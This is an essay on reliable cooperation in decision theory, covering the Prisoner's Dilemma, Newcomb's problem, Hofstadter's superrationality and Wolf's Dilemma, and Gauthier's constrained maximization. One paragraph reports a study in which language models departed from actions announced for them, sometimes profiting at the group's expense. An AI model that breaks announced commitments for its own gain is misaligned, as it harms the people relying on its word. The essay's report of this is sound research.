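# Reliable cooperation without self-modification in agents that reason about their commitments

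## Why a reasoning agent may break its own commitment

Reliable cooperation is a problem in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and in the philosophy of action. Two agents can both see that they would do well if both cooperated, and each may sincerely promise to do its part. But an agent that decides afresh at every choice will reconsider when the time comes to act, and may then find that breaking the promise would serve it better than keeping it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed many remedies. One is the argument that two sufficiently similar reasoners would cooperate without any promise, which philosophers discussed in the 1970s and Douglas Hofstadter brought to a wide readership in 1983.

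### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with one's accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

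The two players are Ada and Ben. Each cell of the payoff table lists Ada's payoff first and then Ben's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ada defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ada and Ben choose once, separately, and never meet again. If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her more whatever Ben does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Ben's payoffs mirror hers, so he defects too, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. A player who switched to cooperation while the other defected would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing only their own move.

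The argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about the other's rationality. It also doesn't assume that the players are selfish. Christopher Morris and Arthur Ripstein, introducing a volume of essays on the philosopher David Gauthier (*Practical Reason and Preference*), describe parents who buy ever larger cars to protect their children from other parents' large cars. The parents all care about someone else, but they would all be better off if everyone drove smaller cars.

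### What a promise adds

Even if Ada and Ben talked first and agreed to cooperate, Ada's promise would not be credible. EconPort's teaching resource *Commitment Problems and Devices* classes the game as a commitment problem, in which people fail to reach their goals because they cannot make credible threats or promises.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) apply two tests to a statement of intention that does not itself change anyone's payoffs. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I will meet you at the second restaurant" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together. Ada's "I will cooperate" passes neither. She wants Ben to believe it whatever she plans, because his cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 3 if she cooperates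 and from 1 to 5 if she defects. If he believes it and cooperates, she has no incentive to carry it out, because she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Ben's promise does not help her either, even if she trusts it. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to his cooperating. Her expected payoff is 3*p* if she cooperates and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, if she defects, so she gains 1 + *p* by defecting. This gain rises from 1 when she is sure he will defect to 2 when she is sure he will cooperate, so believing his promise increases her gain from breaking her own.

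David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century, in a case where the parties act one after the other. Two neighbours have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn is ripe today would gladly promise to help tomorrow. But by tomorrow he will already have had his help, and returning it will only leave him worse off. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security." The farmer who moves second would have as strong a reason to defect even though he knows that the other has cooperated.

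Morris and Ripstein attribute this problem to the usual theory of rational choice, which is forward-looking. An agent who follows it judges each act by its expected consequences. Past events can inform the agent's expectations, but an agreement made yesterday is not a consequence of anything the agent does today. A commitment is therefore redundant if the promised act would have been best anyway, and keeping it is contrary to reason if the act would not.

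A promise therefore makes no difference to a player who recalculates unless it comes with a change in the payoffs, in her beliefs, or in the player herself. A gang that kills informers changes the payoffs so that silence is the better choice, and so does a conscience that makes betrayal painful enough. Such enforcement works, but Morris and Ripstein call it wasteful because it spends resources on getting people to do what is already in their interest. A promise can also change beliefs, but the calculation above shows that greater confidence in Ben is not enough. Ada would have to come to believe that his choice is correlated with hers. Finally, a promise can change Ada herself, so that she no longer chooses by recalculating.

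*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) cites economic experiments in which non-binding communication raised cooperation between people, though the effect depends on trust and tends to be short-lived in one-shot, anonymous encounters. Farrell and Rabin suspect that the subjects often behave as if mutual cooperation brought a psychological reward, so that each wants to cooperate if the other does. If that is right, these subjects are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because their payoffs differ from those in the experimenter's table, and their cooperation doesn't contradict the dominance argument.

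Language models told to maximise their winnings come closer to the player described in the theory. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one-shot games for groups of three to five players. The researchers told each model which action it had "publicly announced", so no model was going back on a promise it had made itself. Each model then chose in private, with no penalty for switching. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to profit from a departure without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to profit at the group's expense, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most of the models, the reasoning given for a departure usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, so they seem hardly to have counted the announcement as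 a commitment.

### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Ada's own choice might be evidence about Ben's, which raises the question of whether she should act on that evidence. Philosophers have mostly debated this through another puzzle, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor with a good record has studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent's choice cannot change what the box already contains.

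Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected value. The agent weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the case of a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

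An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and would do so with any predictor whose accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the contrast, the causal calculation uses the plain probability that the million is in the box, the same for both acts, because neither act affects it. Say that probability is one half:

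- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Any other probability leaves the same gap of $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. This is the dominance argument again.

Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate on the matter without a consensus. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, attributes this partly to authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

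David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the partner in the predictor's place. Suppose Ada thinks that Ben reasons much as she does and will make the same choice with probability 0.9. Her evidential expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting. On this calculation she cooperates, and with these payoffs she would do so whenever the probability of a match was above five sevenths, or about 71%. If she follows CDT, she defects however alike they are, since her choice has no effect on his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with one's psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

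Adopting EDT may not be enough to make Ada cooperate reliably. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a reflective agent learns her own beliefs and desires by deliberating. If whatever makes Ada resemble Ben works through those beliefs and desires, then once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about him, and the evidential case for cooperating disappears. Huttegger defends a version of this argument and thinks it holds in more cases than earlier work suggested, though not in all. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that Ada and Ben may share a way of deliberating, and that she cannot know where it leads until she has decided. If Eells and Jeffrey are even partly right, further deliberation can weaken an agent's reason to cooperate and so make her cooperation less reliable.

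Neal objects more bluntly that when people from a single population are paired at random, those who cooperate do worse on average than those who defect. With the payoffs used here, if a fraction *q* of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1 + *q* less than defectors. Cooperators can do better on average if the population is divided into groups, some more cooperative than others, and people meet only members of their own group. But Ada does not choose her group by cooperating, so Neal sides with CDT.

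Defenders of CDT can concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem would be rational to cultivate a tendency to take one box, since the predictor will detect the tendency and put in the million. They add that taking one box when the time comes is still irrational. On this view, the best kind of agent to be may be one that does not perform the best act. Much of the later debate grows out of this concession.

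### Dispositions, commitments and changes to oneself

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether inborn, trained or chosen. A farmer who always returns help has one, even if he has never promised anything. An agent makes a commitment when it decides now what it will do later, whether or not anything enforces that decision. A farmer who says "I will help you tomorrow" and means it has made a commitment. It is a precommitment if he makes it before the situation arises, so that others can respond to it. His promise is useful to him only if his neighbour hears it before deciding whether to come over today. None of this binds him yet, because he must still decide tomorrow whether to help.

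Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own decision rule, preferences or capacities to alter what it will later do. The farmer would clearly be modifying himself if he took a drug that made ingratitude unbearable to him. He would not be if he left a deposit with the village priest, to be forfeited if he stayed in bed, because that would change his payoffs without changing him. It is harder to say whether he modifies himself if he gives his word and then does not reconsider the next morning.

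### Two kinds of doubt

What he declines to think about matters a good deal. An agent on the point of cooperating can have second thoughts of two sorts, and in Ada's case they might run:

- Doubt about the partner: "Ben cheated the last two people who trusted him. If I cooperate, I will probably get 0."
- Doubt about one's reasons: "Ben has already cooperated. If I defect now, I get 5 instead of 3."

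Doubt about the other party and temptation to defect can each occur without the other. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who is sure of the other has no reason to desert. The only doubt is whether the other will turn up, and hunting the stag is the better bet if the chance of that is above three quarters. Hume's second farmer has no such doubt, because his neighbour already helped him yesterday. His only question is whether he has any reason to help in return.

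Ignoring doubt about the partner can be foolish. It throws away evidence, Ada may lose the 1 she could have had, and anyone who learns of the habit can exploit her to get 5. Ignoring doubt about her own reasons also leaves her worse off, with 3 instead of 5. But suppose Ben cooperates only with people he expects to ignore that kind of doubt. Then the 5 was never available to someone who would take it, and the real comparison is between 3 and 1. A follower of CDT will object that the 5 is available once Ben has moved, and that objection needs an answer. Still, the criticism here is that Ada passed up a gain she might never have been offered if she were the sort of person to take it, not that she misjudged her situation.

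When the players move at the same time and think alike, their doubts are correlated. If Ada finds a reason to defect, she has grounds to suspect that Ben has found it too.

### What "reliable" requires

Reliable cooperation means cooperating whenever the partner does or will, despite temptation and second thoughts, without being exploitable. An agent that cooperates with everybody resists temptation but gets 0 from every defector, while one that defects against everybody is safe but gets only 1 from another agent like it. Ada needs a policy of responding to evidence about Ben, but not to the mere thought that she could do better by cheating him.

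An agent can score well in the prisoner's dilemma without being a reliable cooperator as defined above. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote players for the game as computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, one of them cooperates with its own kind but defects against players that cooperate unconditionally. It scores 5 against an unconditional cooperator, while a program that cooperated would score 3.

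Reliability also depends on Ada and Ben each having some way to tell what the other will do. Seeing an agent's intention is not enough if everyone knows the agent will drop it as soon as doing so benefits the agent. So the question is whether an agent that can still recalculate can cooperate reliably, and what, other than an outside penalty, would make it keep its commitment.

If Ada cooperates by setting aside her doubts about her reasons, she may have changed her decision rule, which would be self-modification even without a drug. Or she may always have treated settled matters as closed, in which case she had nothing to change.

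## Hofstadter's symmetry argument and the spread of doubt, 1983–1985

One remedy requires no change to the agent. Ada only has to notice that Ben faces the same problem and can reason as well as she can. Anatol Rapoport made an argument of this kind in 1966 but did not press it, and Lawrence Davis discussed it in 1977, as Howard recounts in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, made it famous in June 1983 by trying it out on twenty of his friends.

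### A letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter (1985) reprints the column in *Metamagical Themas* and adds his afterthoughts. He wrote to each friend proposing a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Each was to telephone him with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", and he would count that as the person's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were those in Ada and Ben's table, in dollars. If everyone cooperated, each would get 19 × $3 = $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter asked his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, whether or not others made more, and not to consult anyone. He added that they were all about equally bright.

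If *n* of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator gets 3*n* dollars and a defector gets 5*n* + (19 − *n*), or 19 + 4*n*. Defecting therefore pays at least $19 more, whatever the others do.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. A defector who had cooperated instead, with all the other letters unchanged, would have got $18.

Several of the defectors relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the choice to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating but couldn't find one. He reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect what anyone else did, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperation does when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin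 Gardner got lost in a regress about what the others would do if they anticipated him, and reluctantly defected.

The cooperators did not reason as Hofstadter had hoped either. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter thought these were the wrong reasons, so the six choices to cooperate are not evidence that the symmetry argument persuaded anyone.

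Scott Buresh came nearest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everybody's mind worked like his own, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and accurately predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then calculated that his best reply to such a group was to defect. Hofstadter objects that Buresh stopped treating himself as typical at this last step. If the others think as he does, they will make the same calculation.

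### The argument from symmetry

Hofstadter's own argument starts with two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither child's answer influences the other's. Similarly, if reasoning determines what to do in the dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same decision. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason like this superrational. Besides being rational, each relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone else, and so on.

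Nagel replied that the other choices might as well be fixed already. Hofstadter had anticipated this in a postscript to his letter, which asked the friends to imagine that everyone else had answered a week before. He thinks a player should cooperate even with the sealed envelopes on the table. When a child who is about to seal "49" in an envelope corrects it to "39", she changes her mind about what is in all the other envelopes, but she doesn't imagine the digits in them changing. A player who reasons her way from D to C likewise learns something about the other letters without altering them.

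A causal decision theorist can grant all of this and still defect. Lewis (1979) held in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that betraying one's partner is rational even if both are certain they will decide alike. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his twin or clone, though he wavered about his mirror image.

The comparison with arithmetic is also too weak to support Hofstadter's conclusion. It supports the claim that rational players all give the same answer, but not that the answer is to cooperate. A child gets 39 by dividing, not by asking whether she would like everyone to write 39. If the dominance argument is correct, then all rational players defect, and they could never all have got $57. Hofstadter has to assume that a player can choose between the two uniform outcomes as if both were possible, which a follower of CDT denies.

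In an afterthought to his September 1983 column, Hofstadter himself wondered whether his faith in the argument was like faith in the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be either true or false. He imagined one society whose members all find it obvious that cooperating with each other is rational, and another whose members find the opposite just as obvious. He guessed that the cooperating society would last longer. That would be a good reason to prefer living in it, but it is hard to see how it would make the argument valid. He never published a full theory of superrationality, as Demski points out, and made his case through the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other examples.

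### How strong the link must be

Ada and Ben are not copies, so someone who accepts evidential reasoning still has to ask how alike they must be for cooperation to be the better choice. If *m* is the probability that Ben's act matches Ada's, whichever she chooses, she expects 3*m* from cooperating and 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when *m* exceeds 5/7, the threshold mentioned earlier. Playing against nineteen people multiplies both expected payoffs by nineteen, which does not change the threshold.

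The threshold depends on the payoffs. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. Then *m* must exceed (*T* − *S*) / (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*), a threshold that falls as the reward for mutual cooperation rises. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other declines to take his $1,000. The formula gives 0.5005, so a partner barely more predictable than a coin toss would be similar enough.

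In the friends' letters, cooperating was not a sign that others would cooperate, since each cooperator faced five other cooperators and each defector faced six. Hofstadter could answer that none of the friends was superrational, and that the argument applies only to players who are. But then a superrational player needs to know how many of the others are superrational, a point made by a commenter called orthonormal under gwern's 2012 post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*. A superrational player in effect chooses only for the people who reason about symmetry as she does.

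In Hofstadter's game, a block of superrational players should cooperate only if it is large enough. If everyone outside the block defects, it needs at least eight members. Eight players who cooperate get $21 each from one another, compared with $19 each if they defect, while seven would get only $18 each by cooperating. If everyone outside the block cooperates regardless, it needs at least eleven members, because defecting gains more against outsiders who cooperate. Orthonormal concluded that defecting was the correct choice in 1983, since none of Hofstadter's friends had taken the argument seriously.

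Caspar Oesterheld disagreed in the same thread. In his view, someone who thinks of the argument for the first time, and has never seen how others behave, has only one data point, her own decision. She should therefore learn a good deal from it about what the others will do. A player today who has read about such experiments learns much less from her own choice. If Oesterheld is right, publishing the result of the experiment weakened the case for cooperating in the next one.

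Some people seem to treat themselves as typical. In experiments described in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate. Real twins also cooperate with each other more than strangers do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They may do so because they are fond of each other, and nothing suggests that they use the symmetry argument.

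The threshold is lower if Ada cares about Ben. Suppose she values each dollar he receives as much as *k* dollars of her own. With the payoffs in the table, *m* must then exceed 5(1 − *k*) / (7 − 3*k*). If *k* is 1/4, a match probability above 60% is enough.

In a simpler game, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, the effects of kindness and correlation nearly add up. Let *c* be the probability that Ben cooperates if Ada does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. By evidential reasoning, Ada should cooperate when *c* plus her kindness *k* exceeds about one half. (The exact condition is *c* + *k* − *ck*/2 > 1/2, because Ben also bears a cost when he cooperates.) A correlation of 0.3 is too weak by itself, and so is a kindness of 0.3, but together they are enough, although a follower of CDT would count only the kindness.

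### Keeping to the roll of a die

Symmetry doesn't always favour a single uniform act. Hofstadter also considered players who all cooperate with the same probability *p*. In the two-person game, each then expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises steadily from $1 when nobody cooperates to $3 when everybody does, so cooperating with certainty is still best. If everyone had followed Buresh's inclination to cooperate a third of the time, each would have expected about $1.89 per pairing.

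In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, by contrast, the players get nothing if they all make the same choice. Twenty people who cannot communicate learn that a billion dollars will go to whoever sends in a telegram, but only if exactly one person does. Their best shared plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then about 38%, so each player has a little under a 2% chance of winning.

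Most players will roll badly and then have no chance of winning unless they cheat by sending the telegram anyway. Hofstadter objects that a person who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For people who distrust their own willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and then irrevocably sends or withholds the name. A superrational player, he says, would have no trouble holding back without the button.

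This explains what it would be to have made the decision, but not why anyone would stick to it. Symmetry doesn't help after a bad roll either. A player who then holds back is certain to get nothing. If she replies, and everyone else who rolled badly does the same, she will almost certainly still get nothing, so she loses nothing by replying. Her only reason to hold back is that doing so was part of the plan that looked best before the roll. Hofstadter's superrational players need some way of keeping to an earlier plan, and he doesn't supply one.

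Readers of the column had a chance to show such restraint. Hofstadter invited them to enter a lottery as many times as they liked, for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Over a thousand asked for a single entry, and those entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900. Fourteen asked for a googolplex, so a handful of readers who didn't accept the argument were enough to reduce the prize to nothing for everyone. The number who did accept it is unknown, because anyone who rolled a die and stayed away wasn't counted.

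### Wolf's Dilemma

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician specialising in logic, was among those who insisted on defecting. When questioned, he came up with a different game, which Hofstadter named Wolf's Dilemma. Twenty people from the same high school class sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button, and have ten minutes to think. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000. If even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing.

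Hofstadter thought it obvious that one should refrain. Wolf said he would push, even if the other players were all logicians.

A player who is sure that the other nineteen will refrain gets $1,000 by refraining and $100 by pushing, so the only reason to push is doubt about whether the others will refrain. The game is a stag hunt with twenty players, all of whom must cooperate to get the larger payoff.

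Hofstadter worried that even a very small doubt might be fatal to cooperation. A player who reflects that one of the twenty might waver begins to waver slightly herself. She then realises that if she is wavering, the others probably are too, which is much worse than one waverer. Now it seems likely that somebody will push, so she had better push. Everyone else can reason the same way. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

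### How far a small doubt spreads

If each of the other nineteen people independently refrains with probability *q*, refraining has an expected payoff of 1000*q*¹⁹ dollars, while pushing guarantees $100.

| Chance that each other person refrains | Expected value of refraining |
|---|---|
| 99% | $826 |
| 95% | $377 |
| 88.6% | $100 |
| 88% | $88 |
| 50% | less than one cent |

Refraining is the better choice as long as *q* is above about 0.886. A 5% doubt about each person in the group doesn't justify pushing, even though it means a 62% chance that somebody will push. Hofstadter's slide goes wrong when his player moves from "somebody will probably push" to "I had better push", which she should do only if the chance that somebody pushes is above 90%. Small deviations in Wolf's Dilemma leave everyone with a good reason to go on refraining, contrary to brilee, another commenter under gwern's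 post, who described superrational cooperation as an equilibrium that collapses at the slightest deviation.

A player who starts with a large doubt about the others will push the button without that doubt having to grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a group that can succeed only if everyone cooperates, and remarks that only a very trusting fool would join in on a fifty-fifty estimate that each member will cooperate.

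So something has to raise a small doubt past the threshold, possibly the mistake itself. If most people push as soon as they think a push is more likely than not, a doubt of about 4% per person is enough to make them push, and anyone who knows this about them should push as well.

Nervousness could also spread doubt, but the doubt justifies pushing only if it makes people likely enough to push themselves. Suppose each person's chance of pushing is one tenth of the probability they assign to somebody else pushing. An initial chance of 1% per person grows to 1.7%, then 2.8%, then 4.2%, and levels off near 8%. Refraining is then worth only about $210, but that is still more than pushing is worth. If the fraction is 15% instead of a tenth, the chance levels off at about 14% and refraining is worth about $55, which makes pushing the better choice.

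Economists have taken a more rigorous approach. In *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, Carlsson and van Damme (1991) studied games in which a safe choice pays a fixed amount and a risky one pays more as more people take it. One of the methods they compared starts from uncertainty about the payoffs. According to *Group size as selection device*, the result behind this method first covered two players, and Carlsson and van Damme extended it to any finite number.

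In Wolf's Dilemma, the uncertainty might be about how much each player needs the $100. Someone desperate enough will push whatever the others do. Someone slightly less desperate knows that there may be such people among the players, and so pushes too, as do people less desperate still. The chain ends with a player who is indifferent between pushing and refraining. If the differences between people are small, she can't tell whether she is more or less needy than the others, so she considers every number of refrainers among them, from zero to nineteen, equally likely. The chance that all nineteen refrain is then one in twenty, which makes refraining worth $50 to her. Pushing pays $100, so nearly everybody values it at more than $50 and pushes. With fewer than ten players, the same calculation favours refraining.

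Another of Hofstadter's games shows how much depends on the demand for unanimity. In a version with revolvers, everyone who pushes has a one-in-ten chance of dying, and if *N* people refrain, each of them has a one-in-*N*² chance. A player is therefore safer refraining if at least three others do. On the same assumption of independence, refraining is safer whenever each other person refrains with a probability above roughly 18%. Hofstadter nevertheless reports that many people say they would push when they hear the game described, though he admits that he has never seen anyone in such a situation. If they mean it, they either expect very few of their classmates to refrain or haven't calculated the odds.

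### Slow thinkers and sharp ones

Hofstadter concluded from this that brighter players sooner see what there is to fear, so a group of "amiable slowpokes" might do better than a group of sharp logicians. This is an early argument for unreflective cooperation, which means cooperating without weighing the case for defection.

Whether he is right depends on how the doubt spreads. If it spreads through the mistake about probabilities, more thought helps, because a logician who finishes the calculation will see that a 5% doubt is no reason to push. If it spreads through uncertainty about the payoffs, sharper reasoners do worse, because the argument for pushing takes many steps of reasoning about other people's reasoning. People who stop after one or two steps may well refrain and collect their $1,000.

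Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, tested something close to Hofstadter's remark. In their experiment, 185 students in Rome played four two-person stag hunts with different strangers, without learning the results between games. Some had ten seconds for each choice and the rest had as long as they liked. Those under time pressure hunted the stag 62.85% of the time, compared with 52.32% for the others. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry fall back on a habit of everyday life, where hunting the stag may be the norm, though they don't rule out that quicker, more automatic processes would have the opposite effect.

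The difference is in the direction Hofstadter expected, but it would not have helped his twenty classmates. Even if each of the other nineteen refrained 63% of the time, all nineteen would refrain less than once in 6,000 games. Hunting the stag was not clearly the better choice for the students either. In two of the four games, it is better only if the partner hunts the stag at least three quarters of the time, and neither group came near that on average. The time limit also made people decide quickly, but that does not mean it made them worse at reasoning or more trusting.

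Slowness protects people from at most one kind of doubt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slowpokes would also have to overlook the fact that defecting pays more, which Dorothy Denning, one of the defectors, explained to Hofstadter in two short sentences. In Wolf's Dilemma, they are safe only if everyone else is slow too. If Wolf is in one of the cubicles, the other nineteen won't press their buttons and will go home with nothing, when each could have had $100 by suspecting him and pressing.

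## Gauthier's disposition to cooperate and its critics, from 1986

Nineteen trusting classmates lose to Wolf because they cannot tell that he is in one of the cubicles. Someone who could tell, and who cooperated only with people like herself, would avoid their mistake. David Gauthier built a theory of morality around such an agent in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to defend the traditional view that morality is a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. Such a constraint looks irrational if, as economists hold, rationality means maximising one's own utility, a measure of how well an outcome satisfies one's preferences.

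Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer defects whenever defecting benefits her. A constrained maximizer does her part in a joint plan if she expects enough of the others to do theirs that she will end up better off than if nobody cooperated. She defects against people she takes to be straightforward maximizers. Gauthier also requires the plan to divide the gains fairly enough, as Ada and Ben's even split does. If Ada is a constrained maximizer and believes Ben is one too, she cooperates and gets 3, although she could have had 5 by defecting.

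A far-sighted straightforward maximizer will often behave like a constrained maximizer. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that when two players meet repeatedly, agents of either kind can be expected to play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect, only the constrained maximizer still cooperates, provided she expects the other player to be one too.

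Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because people who have it do better. He then argues that if a disposition is rational, so is acting on it.

### Why the disposition might pay

Gauthier begins with transparent agents, who can see each other's dispositions, and compares two arguments. In the first, Ada treats the chance that Ben will cooperate as fixed, so dominance favours being a straightforward maximizer. In the second, which Gauthier endorses, that chance depends on Ada's disposition. If she is a straightforward maximizer, Ben sees this and defects, and she gets 1. If both are constrained maximizers, both cooperate and get 3. If Ada is a constrained maximizer and Ben is not, she sees this and defects, so she still gets 1. Being a constrained maximizer therefore never lowers her payoff and sometimes raises it by 2.

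A follower of CDT can accept this second argument because Ben sees Ada's disposition before he moves, so her acquiring it affects what he does. McClennen says that she benefits from her opportunities to choose, not from the choices she then makes. Her cooperative act still lowers her payoff by 2 when she performs it.

Some game theorists object that rational cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is incoherent, because the payoffs are supposed to represent what the players would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs can represent the preferences a player shows when nobody else's choice affects the outcome. The definition of a payoff then leaves open whether she should act on those preferences in a game.

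Sugden sees constrained maximization as a kind of team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" His example is a footballer who can pass left or right to a teammate, who must run to the same side. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left and an 11% chance if both choose right. Neither is tempted to let the other down. But right is the better choice for each only if the other chooses it, so a player who asks only "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no decisive reason to choose it. Like a team reasoner, a constrained maximizer starts from the joint plan, though she carries out her part only with people she expects to carry out theirs. Gauthier applied conventional rationality to games like the footballers' and used his new theory only for cases of temptation. Sugden thinks the new theory should cover both.

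### Agents who are only partly readable

Real people are not transparent, and Derek Parfit objected that Ada would do better still if she merely appeared trustworthy and broke her promises whenever that benefited her. Gauthier answered that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly accurately, but not with certainty. He then worked out how accurate these judgements have to be.

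The payoff is 1 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each player gets *u*″ from mutual cooperation and a smaller payoff, *u*′, from mutual defection. The share of constrained maximizers in the population is *r*. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a probability *q* that she fails to recognise him and he exploits her. In all other cases, both players defect and get *u*′.

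A constrained maximizer therefore starts from *u*′, gains *u*″ − *u*′ with probability *rp*, and loses *u*′ with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer also starts from *u*′, and gains 1 − *u*′ with probability *rq*. Their expected payoffs are:

- Constrained: *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′
- Straightforward: *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

The first is larger when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) exceeds *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

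*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

The first term reflects what a cheat can gain from constrained maximizers. It is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone yields more than cooperating with her. The second term reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If *u*″ is 2/3, *u*′ is 1/3 and half the population is constrained, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so *p*/*q* must be greater than 3. A constrained maximizer must be more than three times as likely to succeed in cooperating with another as to be exploited by a cheat. At exactly three times, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2, both dispositions give an expected payoff of 0.4. If nine tenths of the population is constrained, a ratio of about 2.1 is enough, but if only a tenth is, the ratio must exceed 11. With Ada and Ben's payoffs,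 which become 0.6 and 0.2 on this scale, an evenly divided population needs a ratio above 2.5.

Gauthier had earlier made the condition look easier to meet. In a 1975 article, he argued that a constrained maximizer must have greater expected utility than a straightforward maximizer, because only the constrained maximizer has any chance of making and keeping an agreement. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that this doesn't follow, because her chance of cooperating must be high enough for the gains to outweigh her losses when others exploit her.

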